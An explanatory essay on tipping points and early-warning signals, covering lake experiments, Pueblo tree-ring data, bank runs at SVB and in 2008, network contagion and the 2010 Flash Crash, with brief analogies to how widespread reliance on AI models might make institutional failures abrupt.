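Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, looked for these signs in a whole lake. They used two small neighbouring lakes in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, according to team member Seekell (2023). In one, they changed the food web by adding largemouth bass, rather than adding phosphorus. Bass eat small fish, which eat zooplankton, tiny animals that graze on algae, so more bass should eventually mean larger zooplankton and more grazing. The other lake, which bass already dominated, was the comparison because it had the same weather.

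The treated lake began with 39 adult bass. The team added 12 in July 2008 and 30 more in two batches the next summer, and by late August 2009 the lake also held about 1,300 young bass. A year later, small fish were about as scarce there as in the comparison lake. Throughout, floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes.

In 2009 and early 2010, the variance of chlorophyll was at times much higher in the treated lake than in its neighbour. The autocorrelation of chlorophyll in the treated lake came close to one, and its rate of recovery came close to zero. These signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

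That is a real success, but the signals appeared a year before the transition ended, when the food web was already reorganising. The team also chose nearly ideal conditions, with a slow driver, very frequent measurements and a comparison lake. They do not know the exact mechanism of the shift, so the result does not confirm the phosphorus equation. Carpenter says in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring, which may not be practical everywhere.

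A later experiment described by Krueger and colleagues tested whether a warning is useful. Researchers added nutrients to a lake and stopped when the indicators crossed preset limits, and a developing bloom of cyanobacteria reversed. The researchers could shut off the nutrient supply, which few lake managers can do.

### Choosing cases that have already collapsed

Most evidence for early warnings comes from history, where researchers pick a known collapse and look for signals in the years before it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that this selection can create the signals. In the fallacy, a prosecutor shows that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match a witness's description, then wrongly concludes that a defendant who matches is very unlikely to be innocent, even though several innocent people in a large city may match.

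Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so no population was approaching the kind of threshold in the lake model, but in 266 simulations the population collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A population can cross the critical size by chance only through a quick series of steps in the same direction, and such a series looks like slowing down.

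These signals would also have been useless as forecasts, because a population partway through such a run was still more likely to recover than to collapse. A follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013), extended the point to any unusually large fluctuation, whether or not a collapse follows. Replicated experiments avoid the problem because researchers choose the cases before they know the outcome.

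### How common the jumps are

Ecologists have also looked for thresholds by combining 36 meta-analyses, which contain 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and land-use change. If ecosystems commonly jumped between two states, the responses should have formed two clusters. They did not in any of the 36 sets, and in only three did their spread change in a way that fitted a new type of response above a threshold. Stronger pressure mostly brought larger and more varied effects.

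This finding does not rule out thresholds in individual ecosystems. In simulations, the same researchers found that modest noise can hide a threshold. Critics added that pooling data from ecosystems with different thresholds blurs those thresholds, much as national telephone statistics blurred hundreds of abrupt local cutovers. But a threshold that nobody can locate is hard to use in a forecast, and the finding is strong evidence against assuming one by default.

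There are similar doubts about whether lakes tip. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that algae in shallow lakes rise linearly with nutrients over several years, with no sign of two states. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, 2023) examined long records from nine lakes, analysing algae and zooplankton separately in each. Only four of the 18 series qualified as critical transitions. In Lake Monona, for example, only the zooplankton series qualified.

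They then asked whether warning signals could distinguish critical transitions from the other cases. The best family of methods was right about 71% of the time on yearly data, with an uncertainty range of 47% to 87%, so it may have done no better than chance. On monthly data, one version of a machine-learning model caught 92% of the transitions but also gave false alarms in 80% of the other cases.

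### Eight centuries of felled trees

One test on a human society uses wood from the American Southwest. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, counted the trees that Pueblo people felled for building each year between about AD 500 and 1300. The outermost ring of a preserved timber gives the year of felling. Building came in bursts. Between bursts, communities broke up and people adopted new styles of settlement, architecture and pottery.

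The researchers divided the record into five periods, removed the long-term trend from each and calculated autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, usually 60 years long. In four of the five periods, both rose before construction collapsed. The researchers compared the data with randomised series that had the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations, and estimated a 0.4% probability that chance would produce the rises in autocorrelation. The result held when they varied the window and the smoothing.

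Climate alone does not explain the collapses. Researchers can also use tree rings to estimate how much land could support maize each year, and every period included bad spells that did not end it. Scheffer and colleagues propose that overcrowding, inequality and violence gradually made the established way of life less attractive, until a fairly ordinary setback could end it.

Their model of this process is short. The average attitude towards change, *A*, runs from −1 (everyone is content) to +1 (everyone wants change), and each year

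A(t) = tanh(P + c A(t−1) + random shocks),

where *P* is how serious people think their problems are, *c* is how strongly they conform to others, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps *A* between −1 and +1. Leaving out the shocks, a society with *c* = 2 flips to wanting change when *P* passes about 0.53 and flips back only when *P* falls below −0.53. If *c* is 1 or less, opinion changes smoothly. Everything therefore depends on the strength of conformity, as it depended on the sharpness of recycling in the lake, and nobody can measure conformity in a society that left no surveys.

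The data have other limits. Felled trees are an indirect measure of discontent. The researchers located the collapses by eye and analysed only periods that ended in one, which introduces the selection bias that Boettiger and Hastings warn about. Comparison with randomised series doesn't remove this bias, because those series did not have to end in a collapse. The data also provide no test for hysteresis, which comes from the model.

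The exception among the five periods also weakens the case for a warning system, because autocorrelation and variance showed no clear trend before the most dramatic change in the record. That period ended in the late 1200s, when the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region. Scheffer and colleagues attribute this departure largely to outside pressures, including a severe climatic downturn. The period was also short, so noisy data could have hidden a signal.

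Warning signs may not indicate what kind of change is coming, either. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two parts of the US Southwest. Mesa Verde's transformation involved violence and social fragmentation, while Zuni society reorganised and remained stable. Settlement sizes became markedly more varied before both transformations, though more so at Mesa Verde. By the definitions used here, only Mesa Verde comes close to a breakdown.

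### Markets, neighbourhoods and faster drivers

Modern data are more plentiful, but results so far are mixed. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) tested variance and autocorrelation before seven crashes in cryptocurrency futures, in which falling prices triggered forced sales that pushed prices down further. It used only information available before each crash and repeated the tests with many window lengths. The signals differed from one crash to another, so a trader relying on the pattern from one could easily have missed the next.

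There are theoretical reasons to expect early warning signals to be unreliable in societies. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), stable movements in other parts of a system with many variables can mask the rise in variance and autocorrelation. An economy has many variables, and an analyst may be watching the wrong ones. According to *Proximity to explosive synchronization determines network collapse and recovery trajectories*, a paper on brain and economic crises, slowing down (slower recovery from disturbances) also precedes smooth transitions, so detecting it doesn't establish that a jump is coming.

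People can also move the threshold. The term "tipping point" became popular through studies of American neighbourhoods that white residents left once the share of Black residents passed some level. Krueger and colleagues report that early researchers found no universal level, while later ones found thresholds that varied by city and were linked to racial attitudes. Between 1970 and 2010 that link weakened, and the availability of housing elsewhere became more important. A threshold estimated in one decade could therefore be wrong in the next.

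Uniformity may remove the warning altogether. In a model of a bundle of fibres, each fibre that breaks shifts its load to the others. If the fibres differ greatly in strength, the bundle fails gradually. If they differ moderately, it collapses after larger and larger bursts of breakage. If they are nearly identical, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle with no earlier bursts. Firms that depend on the same few AI models might resemble the uniform bundle, but this is an analogy, and no one has measured whether it holds.

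The speed of AI progress is a further difficulty. Carpenter and colleagues caution that warning signals may fail if a driver pushes a system across its threshold too fast. Some systems can even tip because the driver changes faster than they can adjust, although the same change would be harmless if it happened slowly. Mathematicians call this *rate-induced tipping*. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon would double ten times in three years, while an agency that publishes annual statistics would produce three data points, too few to show much of a trend in variance.

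### When an institution has two stable states

O'Brien and colleagues use five criteria for a critical transition, and they work for institutions too:

1. The outcome changed abruptly.
2. A positive feedback drove the change. For an overloaded public office, one candidate is that delays cause staff to quit, which causes longer delays. The feedback also has to be strong enough, as the lake with *p* = 2 shows.
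3. The driver changed gradually. The telephone cutovers fail here, since AT&T itself replaced each switchboard in a single step.
4. The outcomes form two distinct groups. The most convincing evidence would be similar offices under the same pressure, some working normally and others stuck with a backlog.
5. There is hysteresis, so returning the driver to just below the original threshold does not restore the old state.

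An ordinary steep threshold can meet the first four criteria, so hysteresis is the decisive one. It is also the hardest to test for AI, because researchers need to see what happens when a driver falls, and AI capability keeps rising. They would have to vary something reversible between AI and the institution, such as a fee, a limit on submissions or access to a tool. If an office recovers soon after restoring an old fee, it probably had one stable state and too much work. If it stays stuck at a fee that once kept it working, and adding staff and clearing the backlog make no lasting difference until the fee goes much higher, the case for two stable states is much stronger.

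Without hysteresis, officials can wait for trouble and then reverse the last step, but if there is hysteresis, waiting could mean they have to reverse far more. The feedback behind bank runs is well understood, and in some models human skill collapses as AI improves, but a plausible feedback meets only one of the five criteria.

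## Banks in 2008 and 2023: slow losses, sudden runs and contagion

Banks take in money that depositors can withdraw at any time and put most of it into loans and bonds that repay over years. A bank therefore has two possible states, much like a shallow lake: it can survive if its depositors stay, and it fails if they all leave. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, built up publicly visible losses over a year. Its customers then withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023 alone.

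### A year of losses and a day of withdrawals

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure. Interest rates were very low, and SVB put much of the new money into long-term, government-backed bonds. These bonds were almost certain to be repaid in full, but the market price of such bonds falls when interest rates rise, because new bonds offer a better rate.

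The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the same review, gives enough detail to estimate how much rising interest rates reduced the value of the bank's bonds. At the end of 2022, SVB held roughly $91 billion of bonds that it meant to keep until they matured. Their average duration, a measure of sensitivity to interest rates, was 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in long-term rates cut their market value by about 6%, or $5 billion to $6 billion. The losses grew roughly in proportion to the rise in rates, with no threshold.

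Most of the figures in the timeline below come from the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Capital is what would be left for the owners if the bank paid its debts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Unrealised losses on the bonds SVB plans to keep are $1.3 billion |
| March 2022 | The Federal Reserve's interest rate is 0.25%, and SVB has over $200 billion in deposits |
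| April 2022 | Investors start to increase their bets against SVB's shares |
| December 2022 | The interest rate reaches 4.5%, and the unrealised losses reach $15.2 billion, against capital of $15.5 billion |
| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces that it has sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wants to raise over $2 billion from investors |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of the remaining $166 billion |
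| 10 March 2023 | Customers ask for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closes the bank |

SVB made its position worse in 2022 by removing the hedges that protected it against rising interest rates, because it expected rates to fall. By the end of that year, the loss from selling all its long-term bonds would have used up nearly all its capital. SVB did not have to record this loss while it kept the bonds, but it would have to sell them if too many depositors withdrew their money.

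SVB's published accounts showed the losses. Yet on 1 March 2023, 12 of the 24 stock analysts who covered the bank recommended buying its shares, 11 holding them and one selling them. The share price was fairly stable until the announcement of 8 March, and the credit ratings had not changed for years.

The Federal Reserve's staff knew more but acted slowly. SVB failed their earnings screens from early 2022 and their liquidity screen from the end of that year, according to *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the review. Examiners had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank, about three times the number at similar banks. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required improvements, but SVB collapsed before they could deliver it, and before the review of its interest-rate risk that they had scheduled for May 2023. The run lasted less than two days, so it was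 abrupt for the supervisors as well as the bank.

### Faster than earlier runs

*Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (Rose, 2023) compares the 2022–23 runs with the most severe American runs of 1984 and 2008.

| Bank | Start of run | Insured share of deposits | Share withdrawn | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
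| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate | Late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly 7 days or less |
| SVB | 9 March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more due the next day | 1 day |
| Signature | 10 March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more due the next business day | 1 day |
| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 7 to 14 days |

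Continental Illinois lost an average of 3% of its funding a day during its run, and SVB lost 25% on the only full day of its run. Rose gives a limited role to smartphones and social media, which are a popular explanation for the faster run. Continental's corporate customers could already move money from their own computer terminals in 1984, and the bank's lobby stayed calm while many withdrawal orders arrived in its wire room. Rose estimates that later technology saved smaller depositors anywhere from a few hours to a day or two, but large companies made most of the withdrawals in all three periods. Signature's run consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each.

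In Rose's view, the most unusual feature of the recent runs was how closely connected or similar the depositors were. Many SVB customers had the same venture capital backers, who advised them to leave, and the customers talked to one another during the run. Many customers of Silvergate and Signature were cryptocurrency firms that used the banks' own networks to pay each other within seconds, and they could see when other firms stopped doing business there. Continental also relied on large uninsured depositors, but they came from many industries.

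Seven runs are too few to separate the effect of connections from that of technology or insurance. But the comparison with Continental is useful, because few of its deposits were insured and customers could withdraw electronically, yet it lasted ten days. The result also fits the farming example, in which similar farmers switched at about the same time. SVB's depositors had another reason to move together, because each withdrawal made it riskier for the others to stay.

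### Two outcomes for the same bank

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains how a bank run can be rational for everyone who joins it. Suppose 100 people deposit $1 each. The bank invests the money in a project that returns $1.50 per dollar after two years, but only $1 if the bank ends it after one. After one year, 25 depositors turn out to need their money, while the other 75 can wait. The bank pays $1.10 to anyone who withdraws after one year and divides what is left after two years among those who waited.

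| Number who withdraw after one year | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.45 |
| 50 | $1.35 |
| 72 | $1.11 |
| 80 | $0.90 |
| 90 | $0.15 |
| 91 or more | Nothing |

If a patient depositor expects only the 25 to withdraw, waiting is better because it pays $1.45, while withdrawing pays $1.10. If the depositor expects 80 people to withdraw, it is better to join them. The bank therefore has two equilibria, or outcomes in which nobody would gain by changing only their own decision. In one, 25 people withdraw and the project continues. In the other, everyone tries to withdraw, the bank ends the project, and the last people in the queue get nothing.

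The bank cannot remove this weakness without removing the service it provides. If it paid only $1 to people who withdrew early, depositors would have no reason to run, but they would also gain nothing from using the bank.

Diamond and Dybvig's model does not predict whether a run will happen. In the model, anything that makes people expect a run can start one, including a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots. The model explains how a bank can suddenly face a run, but not why a run would hit SVB rather than a bank with smaller losses.

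### How a little uncertainty produces a single cut-off

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin connected the run to the bank's condition in *Global Games* (2000), by showing that there is often only one equilibrium if people have slightly different information. The simple version below follows *Morris-Shin and Global Games* (Angeletos, 2004), a set of MIT lecture notes.

The bank's strength, *θ*, is the share of depositors who must withdraw to make it fail. A depositor who withdraws loses *c*, which could stand for lost interest or a damaged relationship with the bank, but gains 1 if the bank fails. One who stays gains and loses nothing. If everyone knows *θ* exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, the bank can either survive or suffer a run, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

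If each depositor has a slightly different private estimate of *θ*, those with very low estimates withdraw whatever they expect others to do. People with slightly higher estimates expect many others to have low estimates and withdraw, so they withdraw too, and the same reasoning applies to people with estimates a little above theirs. A similar chain runs downwards from people whose estimates are so high that they stay whatever happens. The two chains meet at a single cut-off, and depositors withdraw if their estimates are below it and stay if they are above it.

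A depositor exactly at the cut-off can't tell whether most other estimates are higher or lower. To this person, every share of withdrawals between 0% and 100% seems equally likely, so the chance that the share reaches *θ* is 1 − *θ*. Withdrawing and staying are equally good when this chance equals the cost, which gives

θ* = 1 − c.

If *c* is 0.7, the bank fails when its strength is below 0.3. The number of people who withdraw when its strength is just above or below that level depends on the typical error in their estimates.

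| Typical error in private estimates | Share withdrawing at strength 0.31 | Share withdrawing at strength 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 68% |
| 0.005 | 0.6% | 93% |
| 0.002 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

In every row, the bank survives at a strength of 0.31 and fails at 0.29. When depositors' estimates are very precise, almost none of them withdraw at 0.31 and almost all withdraw at 0.29. More precise private information therefore makes the run more abrupt, because depositors' estimates are nearly the same and fall below the cut-off together.

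If a banking app lowers the cost of withdrawing, *c*, from 0.7 to 0.5, the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and some banks that would have survived now fail. Easier withdrawals could therefore make runs more common as well as faster. Rose's comparison of speeds does not measure this effect.

Public news can bring back the possibility of two outcomes, because each depositor then knows something about what all the others have heard. If private estimates have a typical error of 0.01, this can happen once the typical error in the public news falls below about 0.06, even though the news is still much less precise than the private estimates. SVB's announcement on 8 March may have worked this way. Anyone could already find its bond losses in its accounts, but that day each depositor learned that the others were hearing about them too. Silvergate announced the same day that it was closing, which added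 to the bad news that everyone shared.

Economists have long argued about whether runs destroy sound banks or only bring down banks that were already failing. In the Morris–Shin model, weakness determines which banks suffer runs, but a bank with a strength of 0.29 would still survive if its depositors stayed. SVB seems to fit this description, since its capital was almost gone at market prices but its bonds would have repaid in full over time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Federal Reserve's reviewers warn that the causes of a single failure are hard to separate.

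### How losses spread in 2008

The 2008 crisis began with slow losses. American house prices peaked in 2006 and fell for several years, and more and more borrowers with poor credit stopped repaying their mortgages. These losses were modest compared with the world's financial system. But in September 2008 several of the largest American financial firms failed or needed rescue within weeks, because they relied on short-term loans, owned similar assets and owed one another money.

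Investment banks such as Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had few ordinary depositors. They borrowed from money-market funds and other firms, often overnight, and expected to renew the loans each day. Lenders could start a run by refusing to renew. Diamond and Dybvig had pointed out in 1983 that their reasoning applied to any firm whose debts fall due sooner than it can sell its assets at a fair price. Bear Stearns's cash and easily sold assets fell from about $18 billion on Monday 10 March 2008 to about $2 billion by Thursday evening. This fall supports Rose's view that large professional lenders could withdraw funding very quickly well before 2023.

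A firm that loses its funding has to sell assets, and borrowing makes these sales much larger than the original loss. Suppose an investment bank owns $100 of assets, bought with $4 of its own capital and $96 of loans, and its lenders allow at most $25 of assets for each dollar of capital. If the assets lose 1% of their value, capital falls to $3, so its lenders allow only $75 of assets. The bank must sell $24 of its remaining $99. If many firms own the same kind of assets, these *fire sales* lower the price for all of them, which causes new losses and more sales.

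Firms also lost money directly when a *counterparty*, a firm that owed them money under a loan or contract, failed. Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund of about $62 billion, had invested a little over 1% of its money in Lehman's debt. On 16 September it announced that its shares, which investors had treated as safe as cash, were worth 97 cents on the dollar. Within two days, investors asked for about $40 billion back and withdrew money from other funds that had lost nothing on Lehman. Meanwhile, the insurer AIG owed large sums to banks that had bought protection against losses on mortgage bonds. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to prevent a failure that would have passed those losses on to the banks.

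Each of these channels could turn a small loss into a larger one elsewhere. Anxious lenders could also withdraw money from firms with little connection to the original problem, which makes contagion hard to predict from a list of who owes money to whom.

### Links that protect and links that spread

Financial links can also make the system safer by dividing a loss among many firms. A hypothetical group has 12 banks, each with $4 of capital and $20 lent to other banks in the group. If a bank loses more than $4, it fails and its lenders recover nothing.

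| How the banks lend | Banks lost if one fails | Banks lost if three fail |
|---|---|---|
| In a ring, each to one neighbour | 12 | 12 |
| Each to all the others equally | 1 | 12 |
| In four separate groups of three | 3 | 3 to 9 |

In the ring, one failure costs the neighbouring bank $20, which makes it fail too, and losses spread around the whole ring. If every bank lends to every other, one failure costs each survivor only $1.82, but three failures cost each survivor $5.45, and all of them fail at once. Dividing the banks into separate groups protects them less well against a single failure but prevents losses from reaching every bank.

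Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, found this pattern in a more realistic model, which allowed for networks of arbitrary structure and falling asset prices, and called it "robust-yet-fragile". Contagion in such a system may be unlikely but extremely widespread when it happens. More links tend to make contagion less likely without making it less severe. Gai and Kapadia explain why the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was a poor guide to how it would handle the next one.

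In 2015, Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi reached a related result, with a threshold in the size of the shock. In their model, when shocks are small, a network that links every bank to every other is the most stable and the ring is the least. When shocks are large, the fully linked network becomes as fragile as the ring, and groups of banks with only weak links between them are more stable. This is a second way for a smooth cause to have an abrupt effect, because links that share small losses harmlessly spread failure once losses pass the threshold.

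These results are theoretical and depend on details such as how much lenders recover from a failed bank. Real networks have a few very large, well-connected banks. Adding such hubs to Gai and Kapadia's model makes the system more resilient to the failure of a randomly chosen bank but more vulnerable to the failure of a hub.

### What stopped the runs

One remedy in Diamond and Dybvig's model is for the bank to announce that it will stop paying after a set number of early withdrawals. In the example with 100 depositors, any limit from 25 to 72 would work, because patient depositors would know that enough money would remain for them. But the bank has to know in advance how many people will really need their money early, because if it sets the limit too low, some of them can't get it.

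*Deposit insurance* avoids this problem. If the government guarantees deposits, patient depositors no longer need to worry about what others do. In the simplest version of the model, this guarantee prevents the run, so the government never has to pay. A *lender of last resort*, usually a central bank, can instead lend to a bank that is short of cash so that it doesn't have to sell its assets at a loss. Diamond and Dybvig consider this less reliable when assets are risky, because depositors may doubt that the central bank will choose to lend.

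American officials used both remedies in March 2023. On the Sunday after SVB failed, they promised that its depositors and Signature's would "have access to all of their money starting Monday, March 13", according to a timeline by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The Federal Reserve also introduced a lending facility (Rosengren and Comati, 2026). It let banks borrow against bonds at face value instead of their lower market price, which removed much of the need for fire sales.

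Markets did not calm down at once. According to Good Morning America's *A timeline of the Silicon Valley Bank collapse*, First Republic's shares fell 65% on Monday before trading stopped, then rose nearly 60% on Tuesday. They were still about 44% below their price before Monday's fall. Customers withdrew about 14% of the bank's deposits on Friday, another 23% on Monday, after the announcement, and a further 20% before the run subsided later that month.

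It is unclear whether the government's measures caused the slowdown. Only 32% of First Republic's deposits were insured, and customers withdrew 57% in total, so most of the depositors with a reason to run may already have left. Eleven large banks had also deposited $30 billion there in March, CBS News reported in *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs*. First Republic still failed. JPMorgan Chase took over its deposits, and the failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $13 billion, according to the financial website Bankrate.

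There is better evidence that insurance reduces withdrawals within a bank. At Washington Mutual, where insurance covered 74% of deposits, most withdrawals came from uninsured accounts. The United States also had many bank runs before it introduced federal deposit insurance in the 1930s and few in the decades after, although it reformed banking in other ways at the same time.

Four days after Lehman's bankruptcy in 2008, the Treasury guaranteed existing investments in money-market funds. Withdrawals slowed sharply and the Treasury never had to pay a claim, as Diamond and Dybvig's model predicts. But the Federal Reserve started new lending programmes at the same time, so the guarantee may not fully explain the slowdown.

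Emergency lending also requires preparation. In 2022, SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and when the run came it lacked the collateral arrangements it needed. The Federal Reserve's reviewers think better arrangements would probably not have saved the bank, but might have made its failure more orderly.

Protecting banks and depositors can also encourage the risk-taking that makes protection necessary, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Depositors with a guarantee have little reason to avoid a reckless bank. Diamond and Dybvig warned that banks expecting a rescue would take on interest-rate risk by funding long-term assets with short-term debts. SVB later did this, but that does not show that it expected a rescue, and the reviewers blame poor management. A commentary on 2008 from the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, does argue that large firms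 expected help because of earlier bailouts, and that they would otherwise have been warier of relying so heavily on short-term debt.

International evidence gives this concern some support. The number of countries with deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's article, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 2002, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. Insurance can therefore stop one run and still increase the risk of a later crisis if supervisors do not limit how banks use insured deposits.

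SVB's breakdown did not spread to the whole banking system. SVB's depositors got their money back, and most other banks kept operating. Officials achieved this in one weekend, largely because they had decades of experience with bank failures and an agency whose job was to handle them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison with AI is strongest where many organisations depend on the same thing. SVB's customers relied on the same investors for money and advice. Firms that rely on the same few AI models could similarly make the same mistake or lose service at the same time. This would be a common shock, because it would hit them all directly without one firm's failure causing another's. Contagion could follow if those firms then failed to pay or supply others.

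People also act on what they expect AI to do. Shareholders can sell a company's shares because of AI news before the company has lost any customers, and trading algorithms can react to one another within seconds. AI could also contribute to an ordinary bank run. If many companies let AI agents built on the same model manage their cash, the agents might reach nearly identical estimates of a bank's strength and move money at almost no cost. In the Morris–Shin model, similar estimates make a run more abrupt, and lower withdrawal costs make more banks vulnerable.

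The comparison with banks is much weaker for institutions that do not owe people money on demand, such as courts, universities and most employers. Bank runs are fast because depositors have a legal right to immediate payment, the bank can't pay everyone at once, and those who arrive first get more. If too many people file lawsuits, the court develops a backlog, but early filers do not use up money that later filers were counting on. People can lose confidence in a university quickly, but most of its students will not leave immediately.

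We can therefore test any predicted AI "run" by asking whether people gain by leaving before others, and how quickly they can leave. If they gain little or leave slowly, an institution may still decline badly, but Diamond and Dybvig's model gives no reason to expect it to collapse in a day. The model's main remedy, deposit insurance, is also hard to apply to other institutions. A government can guarantee deposits because it can raise taxes or create money, but it can't produce thousands of trained judges over a weekend.

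## The 2010 Flash Crash and the spread of behaviour among AI agents

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes, although no large bank or company had failed, and recovered almost as quickly. It was much faster than the run on SVB, which took less than two days. Computer programs did much of the trading and reacted to one another faster than people could step in. The crash is a useful precedent for AI agents that act on what other agents do.

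### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed prices down that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, unfilled orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

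At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3%. Other firms bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too.

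In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, often with one another, but their combined holding grew by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7%, and the value of waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

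Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many trading firms' programs paused automatically after sharp price moves, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or some disaster had happened. Many firms stopped trading. Some customers' orders then met only placeholder quotes, which firms posted far from the real price because a rule required them to always quote a price. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m.

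### How a selling rule can feed on itself

The selling program used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times, including the first sale. If *m* stays constant and is below about 11, the program's sales settle at

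0.09 × 20,000 / (1 − 0.09*m*) contracts a minute.

| Times each contract changes hands | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 3,300 |
| 8 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | Grow without limit |

If *m* is above about 11, each minute's sales create enough volume to make the program sell even more in the next. A real program would eventually run out of contracts, and the joint report does not estimate *m*, so this example shows only how such a rule could turn slightly busier trading into much faster selling.

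### Who sold, and what caused the crash

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade to follow more than 15,000 accounts. Based on trading in the three days before the crash, they identified 16 high-frequency traders and a larger group of slower middlemen. Together, the two groups never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts. According to the joint report, between 2:32 and 2:45 investors who meant to keep their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. That was at least five times what the two groups were willing to hold, so the price had to fall far enough to attract other buyers.

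This could happen without the high-frequency traders behaving unusually. Their holdings were related to prices in about the same way during the fall as on the earlier days, whereas that relationship changed for the slower middlemen. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders already made 34% of all sales into waiting buy orders and 55% of the last such sales before the price dropped a step. A test of each program on a normal day might therefore have found nothing wrong.

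The large sale was an important trigger, but it can't by itself explain the crash. The joint report's figures imply that the program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute while prices fell and about 6,700 a minute as they rose afterwards. The number of willing buyers mattered at least as much as the amount for sale. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit.

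Other researchers emphasise a breakdown in the usual link between futures and share prices, or signs of one-sided trading hours earlier. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much those orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

The Flash Crash is only a partial example of a smooth cause with an abrupt effect. Its immediate trigger was one unusually large order, placed when traders were already nervous. The gradual change was the growth of automated trading, which left much of the work of matching buyers and sellers to firms with no duty to keep doing it. The crash was a cascade, and the market for some shares stopped working for several minutes. It recovered the same afternoon, so there was no sign of hysteresis.

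### What a pause can do

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. The E-mini safeguard pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would push the price more than six index points beyond its last level. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price. The pause gives slower buyers time to arrive and stops programs from reacting to each other's latest trade.

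The timing on 6 May suggests that the five-second trading pause worked, since selling pressure eased during it and the price recovered soon afterwards. But this is one event with no comparison case, and the price might have recovered anyway. The pauses in individual firms' programs made the fall worse because they removed buyers while sellers could still trade, so a pause is safer when it applies to everyone in a market at once.

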